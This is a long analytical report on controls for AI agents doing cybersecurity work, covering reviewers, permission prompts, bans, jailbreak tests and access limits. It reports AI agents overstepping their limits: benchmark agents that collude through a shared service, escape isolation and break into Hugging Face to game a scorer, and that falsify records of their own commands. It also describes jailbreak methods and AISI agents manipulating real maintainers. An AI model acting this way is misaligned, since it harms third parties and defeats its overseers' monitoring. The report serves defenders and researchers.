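The developers ran these tests themselves on different material, so the figures don't show which product is better. The 17% is about nine actions. The 0.9% is the share of requests that users had approved and the reviewer denied, which measures agreement with users more than correctness.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asked for a code change to be tidied up hadn't agreed to have its history overwritten. The hospital's responder could cause the same error by telling the agent to "clean up the infected machines". If the responder instead named the tasks and files to remove, the reviewer could check each action against that list.

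An outside test gives some idea of how much review helps against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the reviewer, so the test shows little about how much it helps. The attacks were also tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

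Harder cases may produce many more errors. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which Anthropic's reviewer missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were reportedly file edits, which skip the reviewer. This account is second-hand, but the weakness follows from the design and conflicts with Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

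A second model is also too large to test completely. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says Auto-review can also approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorization. This is a reasonable safeguard against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it offers little protection if the user is malicious or has ordered the wrong thing.

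### How people respond to permission prompts

The traditional alternative is to ask a person for approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it earlier reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired a research vendor to test whether people notice a dangerous request.

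The vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point over the reviewer alone.

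Repetition made the testers less likely to reject the dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in a practice environment with little at stake, and Anthropic published the results when it made its reviewer the default for most Claude Code users. The hospital's responder would probably pay more attention to a command that named the patient-records server. But a responder who has been awake all night and already approved a hundred requests may not do much better than the testers.

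Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Some users stop the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permit any program written in a language such as Python, which permits nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among OpenAI's own staff. The Honeywell system that Anderson criticized had a similar flaw, because its most powerful code ran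 without the check. Anthropic's automatic mode does not apply the broadest of these permission rules.

People reject requests more often when they can see the whole job. Claude Code users turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. If the hospital's agent makes three changes on each of forty machines, asking about every change would produce 120 prompts. Reviewers would probably read one list of the planned changes more carefully.

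High-risk steps may justify a second approver. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. This works only if the two approvals are independent. If both people rely on the agent's summary, and that summary is based on the planted sentence about the backup job, both may approve leaving the foothold in place. The second person should check the machine or the backup schedule directly.

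### Logs and reversible steps

A log records what the agent did but doesn't block anything. It is useful only if someone reads it in time and the agent can't change it. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that reliably record a compromise instead of preventing it, but warn that a clever attacker can erase the signs. The hospital should therefore send the agent's logs to a separate machine where the agent has no permission to edit or delete them. A log can show that the agent disabled a task at 2:14 a.m., but someone still has to work out whether the task belonged to the intruder.

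Logs are most useful when the hospital can undo the actions they record. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in a setup that rolls back each blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. The hospital could have the agent disable tasks and quarantine suspicious files instead of deleting them. A quarantined file is easy to restore, but a ward may already have gone an hour without access to patient records.

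### A sample policy for the hospital

The hospital could combine these controls in a written policy such as this:

1. The agent may do only what this policy permits. The platform blocks everything else and alerts the responder.
2. To decode the malware, the agent works on a disposable machine with no network connection and no hospital passwords. It may run any program there. Staff erase the machine afterwards.
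3. To reproduce the exploit, the agent may attack one replica server that holds invented patient records. Neither the agent's machine nor the replica can reach the internet or the hospital's network.
4. To remove the foothold, the agent may read logs and list scheduled tasks on forty named machines. It may disable the tasks and quarantine the files on an approved list. It may not delete files, change passwords or connect to other machines.
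5. The responder and a colleague who knows the hospital's software approve the list before the first change.
6. The agent changes five machines and stops. It continues after staff confirm that those machines still work.
7. The agent's account expires after four hours. The responder gets a warning 30 minutes earlier and can renew it.
8. The agent can't edit this policy, approve its own requests or alter its logs.

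Rule 4 is strict because it covers machines that matter, whereas rule 2 can give the agent great freedom on a worthless one. A single setting for all three jobs would either allow the agent too much during the removal or restrict it too much during the decoding.

The hospital can still get the policy wrong. Someone might list a machine the intruder never touched, or leave out the forty-first infected one. *Agenra* makes the general point that a monitor can't enforce a rule nobody wrote. Staff should test the policy before an incident by trying actions it should block, such as connecting from the disposable machine to the hospital's network.

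### OpenAI's advice, and the cost of tight limits

In August 2026, OpenAI gave similar advice to members of its Daybreak programme. It told them to run security work in controlled environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to test the boundaries of those environments regularly. It also advised them to define which systems the agent is authorized to use and which actions it may take, and to enforce those limits with permission profiles. Finally, it recommended having Auto-review check actions outside the sandbox, and increasing monitoring and human oversight for riskier work.

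OpenAI is also "strongly encouraging" these customers, through the app's default settings and design, to replace Codex's full-access mode with Auto-review. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risk from misuse and misalignment. Loosening the controls in the model therefore makes controls on its actions more important, but OpenAI leaves much of their operation to the customer.

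The advice fits the hospital's first two jobs well. The third takes place on production systems by definition, so the hospital would have to rely on scope, review and human oversight without isolation.

Limits on actions also get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI says it designed Auto-review to block credential searches and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. A responder may need to search for passwords that the intruder has exposed, or wipe a machine that nobody can clean. Organizations can customize the review policy to permit these actions, but every exception also increases the damage a mistaken or deceived agent can do.

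Stricter designs can reduce how many tasks an agent can finish. *ConfGuard* describes CaMeL, a system that sets the agent's plan in advance using only the user's trusted request and tracks where each piece of data came from. It completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted data. An unrestricted agent might also fail some of the remaining 23%. But a fixed plan poorly suits incident response, where what the agent finds on one machine determines where it should look next.

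People switch off limits that irritate them too much. Trębacz and colleagues say that frequent approval requests lead Codex users to switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly made ease of use a design principle because people have to apply protection routinely for it to work.

### Text that a user copies out

None of these controls limits what people do with text once they have it. If the agent displays the exploit it tested on the replica, the responder can paste the code into an email or photograph the screen.

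Saltzer and Schroeder call control after release "putting strings on information". They wrote in 1975 that computer systems that did this were rare and incomplete. Their example from outside computing was the "Top Secret" label, which can't stop a reader from passing a document on but gives notice of a restriction backed by severe penalties. The hospital could rely on its employment rules in the same way.

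The hospital could also keep the exploit on the isolated machine and show the responder only which servers are vulnerable. This would be an output limit run by the hospital instead of the provider. The result would be harder to check because the responder couldn't read the code.

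## Evidence on malicious users: what refusals, bans and access limits prevent

The hospital's policy works because the hospital wants to contain its agent. A criminal gang using the same model would have no reason to write such a policy, or could write one that lists its victims as permitted targets. That leaves the AI provider's controls. Most of the evidence on how well these controls stop attackers comes from the providers, and it mainly covers attackers they caught.

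### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that an espionage group was using Claude Code to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

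Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful work. The operators got past this training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, which according to Anthropic looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The company estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A model that could have checked the claim, or seen all the jobs together, might have refused.

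Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests and kept up several operations per second, which no human tester could do. A filter that judged one request at a time would have missed this pattern.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate. The bans stopped those accounts from using Claude, but they couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the operators had handed their access to the breached systems to other teams for longer-term use. For an organization already breached, the notification was probably more useful than the ban. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, and it doesn't report whether the group returned under new accounts or moved to another model.

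Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. More reliable models would remove this obstacle.

Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its monitoring as effective. Its admission that a false claim misled the model is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company. The case also reflects the safeguards of 2025, and Anthropic says it has since improved its cybersecurity classifiers.

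### Why the customer's action controls do little

The GTG-1002 attackers used a form of review before execution. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and one of them then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Because the reviewer was an attacker, the review made the attack more reliable.

The group also controlled the rest of the setup. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group ran Claude Code on a machine equipped for penetration testing and connected it to open-source attack tools. Anthropic could have shipped Claude Code with tighter default permissions, but the group could have loosened them.

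Only the victim's own action controls can hinder an attacker. For instance, if a hospital gives each account narrow permissions, a stolen password won't open the patient database. This protection works whichever model the intruder uses.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a breached network.

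Anthropic scores each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share of accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also devised the score itself, and Claude grades one of its components, the user's technical skill.

Anthropic gives no estimate of how much harm the bans prevented. It describes 560 accounts as having used Claude for malware, which suggests that many of the 832 accounts were banned only after the model had helped. Anthropic also doesn't report how long each account had been active, what its user got from Claude, or whether the user came back, which one would need to know to judge what the bans achieved.

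The sample has other limits. Guru and colleagues studied only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, choosing those that had left enough detail to analyse. Attackers Anthropic never noticed aren't in the data. The company has since begun screening requests to its most capable models and blocking prohibited ones as they arrive, so earlier cases provide little evidence of how well the screening works.

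Anthropic's total ban figures are much larger but less informative, because they cover violations of every kind and the company gave no separate figure for cybersecurity. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users appealed about 398,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 (11%) of those. The reversals don't include wrongly banned users who never appealed. A mistaken ban is also more disruptive than a false refusal. If Anthropic banned the hospital's account during an incident, the responder would lose help with logs and patches as well as with exploits.

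### Tests of the safeguards

Tests can cover safeguards that real attackers haven't yet beaten. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several groups tried to break its safeguards, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, these groups and its staff spent thousands of hours in total. They looked in particular for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful capabilities, and had not found one by 12 June.

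The result suggests that a broad bypass of Fable 5 takes considerable skill or time. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from it, because Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks the testers tried or how many partly succeeded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them later that month. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings.

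In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models, and it aims to make such attacks difficult and to detect them quickly when they succeed.

Independent results for open-weight models are much less encouraging. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their exploit development benchmark used 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far the model got towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. In separate AISI tests, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused tasks, but not consistently enough to impede the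 testing.

### Limits on who can use the strongest models

Anthropic's later misuse figures offer some indirect evidence on access limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarizes Anthropic's report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

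One would expect this if strict screening kept attackers off Fable and vetting kept them off Mythos. But Fable was on the market for only about two months of that period, and Mythos had far fewer users than the other models. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and the reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April suggests that vetting is imperfect.

### The suspension of Fable 5

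The US government briefly imposed a much stricter access limit. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

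The order was based on national security concerns. The immediate concern was the Amazon researchers' bypass, a claimed way to get Mythos-level capabilities out of Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Officials also worried that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*).

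Anthropic disputes that the bypass exposed any such capability. It says even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the exploit code that Fable wrote. It also objected that the order contained no specific details of the security concern, and said it knew of no bypass that had led to harm.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept little of what the bypass had revealed from attackers, and it cut defenders off from Fable for 19 days. The government may have been more concerned that a bypass used to find minor flaws today might, with more work, unlock capabilities that other models lack. But testing before and after the order had not found a bypass that did this.

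The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, and Fable returned the next day. iTnews reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. The order could take effect within hours because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls or can cut off. If Fable had been open-weight, copies would have stayed in use.

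Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, by Anthropic's account. That criterion also applies to refusals more broadly, because a refusal achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

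### The substitution argument

Critics of refusals argue that attackers can substitute an open-weight model for a closed one. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a provider's screening.
2. Open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones.
3. Attackers can obtain and run them.
4. Refusals in closed models therefore burden mainly defenders.

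The first premise is well supported. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the model. Users can also often train out the model's built-in refusals. The premise doesn't cover people who use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can still screen requests and close accounts.

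AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The first of its two tests used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and finding vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. The second used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate.

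| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The trend therefore supports the second premise. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its setup to maximize their performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence, since they come from fewer tests.

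Open-weight models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from before those jumps. Kimi K3 later became the strongest open-weight model in such tests, but it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. The second premise therefore roughly holds for closed models that are half a year old, but not for the best ones available in mid-2026.

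**Whether attackers can run them.** Cost is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices, costs about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those prices are for the developers' own hosted services, and an attacker who wants to avoid any provider's monitoring must buy or rent suitable hardware and keep it running. A state agency can do this easily, but someone with only a laptop can't run a model of this size.

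Attackers also keep using closed models. GTG-1002 and the people behind the 832 banned accounts chose Claude, and the malicious users in Cisco Talos' logs used commercial coding tools. They may have wanted a better model or a more convenient one, and would lose that advantage if they had to switch. This evidence is one-sided, because a provider's records can't include attackers who run open-weight models privately.

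**Whether the conclusion follows.** Even if all three premises were true, refusals would be useless only if every attacker who met one got the same result elsewhere. The harm that a control prevents depends on three quantities:

attacks prevented = attacks attempted × share the control stops × share of those that don't succeed by other means

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with a closed model and its safeguards stop 80% of them. If three-quarters of those 800 switch to another model and succeed, the safeguards have still prevented 200 attacks. The substitution argument in effect depends on nearly everyone who is blocked succeeding with another model. The Hugging Face case suggested that this is more plausible for log analysis than for chaining exploits.

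Delay can also be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Suppose the newest models can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers gain the same capability after four months, about 520 flaws remain, compared with about 320 after seven months.

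This benefit depends on defenders being able to use the models during the delay. If false refusals slow the repair rate to 5% a month, about 815 flaws remain after four months and 700 after seven. A provider that refuses attackers and defenders alike therefore wastes much of the time it gains. Access tiers and patch-only products let defenders work while most attackers wait.

Providers could run blocked requests through the best open-weight models to find out which refusals add little protection, and could relax the blocks on dual-use tasks where those models perform as well as their own. They would need to repeat the comparison often, since open-weight models that are a few months behind can catch up between reviews.

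### What only the provider can do

The provider is the only party that can screen every request to a closed model, compare activity across many accounts, and cut off a user who doesn't want to stop. It can also update its filters for everyone when it learns of a new attack. A bank that GTG-1002 targeted could see suspicious traffic on its own network, but not the group's preparations to attack 29 other organizations.

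Monitoring burdens honest customers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data on Fable, which it says helps it study and fix jailbreaks.

Even the provider can rarely tell whether it prevented an attack. If a refusal makes someone give up, there is no break-in to record, but the provider's records look the same if that person switches to an open-weight model and succeeds. A low number of known attacks might mean that the safeguards work, that attackers have gone elsewhere, or that the monitoring misses attacks.

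Providers could publish more useful figures than the number of accounts they ban, such as the time between an account's first clearly malicious request and its ban. They could also report how far the attack had progressed by then, since banning someone who is still scanning for targets prevents more than banning someone who has already copied a database. Investigators working for the victims could record which model an intruder used, when the evidence shows it, and whether the intruder had switched from another model.

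## Evidence on agents that exceed their instructions: which controls held and which failed

When an agent exceeds its instructions, there may be no malicious user to ban. The most serious case described publicly began at OpenAI, where researchers were testing how well models could write exploits. The agents broke into another company while looking for a way to cheat on the test. Identity checks would not have helped, because OpenAI's own staff were running the test. Much of the other evidence also comes from tests in which someone had deliberately switched off part of the model layer.

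### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability didn't allow the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

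OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents all used the same internal service to get software packages. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, and flaws in the service gave them a way to reach the internet.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate its agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol powered the rest.

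The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by using credentials that its users had exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the systems themselves. Within 13 hours of running their first command there, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

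OpenAI first explained the agents' attack on a company as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so the agents could get around it. Many agents could already produce the right flag without completing the task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so these agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

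### Which controls were on

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the evaluation without its production classifiers. It also left out Auto-review and its products' system prompts, which include standing instructions to stay within bounds.

It is less clear how far OpenAI had weakened the trained refusals. OpenAI (2026) first said that all the models had "reduced cyber refusals". Wijk and colleagues found that Sol's cyber classifiers were off but that Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, which is a model trained to comply with nearly any request. As far as they could tell, the research model wasn't one either, though OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report. "Reduced cyber refusals" might therefore refer mainly to the missing classifiers. However, in OpenAI's August test, Sol still declined 98% of advanced security requests without screening. Either OpenAI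 had loosened Sol's refusals for the benchmark, or Sol is much more willing to write exploits when the task is presented as a benchmark.

| Control | State during the evaluation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request screening | Off | Not tested |
| Trained refusals | On, possibly weakened | Very few agents declined to take part |
| Product system prompts and Auto-review | Off | Not tested |
| Task rules permitting only the specified vulnerability | On | Agents discussed the rules at length and broke them |
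| Separation between agents | On | Failed through the shared package service |
| Block on internet access | On | Stopped a direct attempt but failed through the package service |
| OpenAI's security monitoring | On | Raised alerts before the attack and six days after it |
| Hugging Face's security monitoring | On | Detected the intrusion |

The separation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on the package service, so weaknesses in that service defeated both. Suppose two controls each miss 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both, but if they share a weakness, the figure could be as high as 10%. OpenAI now says controls should be independent, and it has removed the package service from this research environment.

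Some limits on the agents' actions held. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct connection to the internet. At Hugging Face, a Sol agent stole a credential whose narrow permissions kept the agent from reading more of the system. Agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal says the isolation between its customers was not compromised.

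### Alerts that didn't stop the evaluation

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, replaced it and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by just after midnight on 8 July.

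OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp in early July how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its infrastructure, and the investigation linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion the following day.

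The main weakness in OpenAI's monitoring was therefore how people responded to alerts. Staff knew two weeks before the break-in that agents were communicating through the package service, but judged this tolerable. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The hospital could adopt a similar rule for its own agent and name a person on each shift with the authority to stop the agent.

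The failed isolation may also have made the research model worse by teaching it to look for gaps in other systems. OpenAI trained the model while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs.

### How far the models restrained themselves

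Wijk and colleagues found agents writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task's scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. These findings contradict an earlier report by Fortune (2026), published in late July, that the models didn't know they were hacking and were only completing a task.

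Such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

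These findings are limited by how the transcripts were read. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, and the investigators relied on Sol-based agents to read most of them. Those agents made errors, and Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying but say they might have missed it. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents knew the attack was out of scope. The figure of about 700 attackers is an estimate from automated classification.

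The agents might have shown more restraint in ordinary use, because OpenAI had instructed them to write exploits, given some of them impossible tasks and left out its usual standing instructions. Still, an agent doing defensive work can also get an impossible task, such as reproducing an exploit on a replica server whose settings block it. The ExploitGym results suggest that the hospital should worry most about its agent trying the live server when this happens.

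### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented it?

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. In its technical report six days earlier, it had made the weaker claim that they would have detected the activity as unsafe. The report describes tests of three safeguards and calls the results for two of them preliminary.

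OpenAI says that its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers. That is plausible, but the classifiers would have been flagging the exploit development that the evaluation assigned. Blocking that work would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the evaluation itself. OpenAI's claim doesn't show that screening can distinguish authorized exploits from unauthorized ones, as defenders need it to. It also doesn't apply to verified defenders on Daybreak Blue, because that tier removes the screening.

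The second test is more relevant to defenders. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the systems around its task. With the system prompt and software that Codex uses in production, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large reduction, but OpenAI was running so many agents that it could still leave some that attack. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack surrounding systems, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number from 1,000 to 10. Even a few could matter, because in July a single agent started the main message board and hundreds of others built on what it had found. But a better system prompt would presumably also have made the others less willing to join.

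In the third test, OpenAI ran Auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking most of them might have been enough to stop the attack, since one missing step can end it. But the records can't show whether the agent would have stopped after a denial or tried another route.

The agents had also learned to falsify records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests. The most advanced version made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. A reviewer that saw only the apparent command could have approved it because it looked harmless, though the steps to set up the deception were visible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the investigators found false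 outputs in transcripts that OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the monitors use a different record.

OpenAI also says the monitor it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But an alert alone might not have been enough, given what happened on 27 June.

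OpenAI believes that the safeguards together would have prevented the attack. That is reasonable, but OpenAI was judging its own products after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The claim also covers request screening, standing instructions and action review together, so we can't tell from it which of them would have been enough alone.

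### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI had its own incident in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with several models, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to prevent misuse. The action controls were also loose, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Scientific American reports that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. They contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. Some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour to try to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code, but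 the maintainer rejected it.

The person being targeted therefore provided the review before execution that the test lacked. AISI acted later, containing the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The activity took place from 25 to 28 July. Responding faster after discovery would have made little difference, but a list of permitted addresses could have blocked contact with outsiders from the start.

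Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with incidents must have been Mythos 5's. If the seven models tested had equal shares of the runs, about 17 each, Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in roughly half of its runs. The actual split may have been quite different, but individual models' rates probably differed widely from the overall 8%.

It is also unclear how far the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper on this point. An agent that mistakes a real maintainer for part of the exercise has made a factual error, which training it to respect other people's systems may not correct. A network rule would work whether or not the agent made that error.

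### Two tests that rank the same models differently

AISI's second study avoided the risk to outsiders by simulating everything. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The study measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) when the task hadn't called for one and the targets were out of scope.

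OpenAI had meanwhile run its own test on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots: runs with an attempt on a decoy target | 56% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation: runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and far more dangerous in AISI's. At most part of this discrepancy arises because OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks. Astra is the more capable model, so it should complete more of the attacks it starts. But Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs, so it must have attempted one at least that often, and OpenAI recorded no attempts at all.

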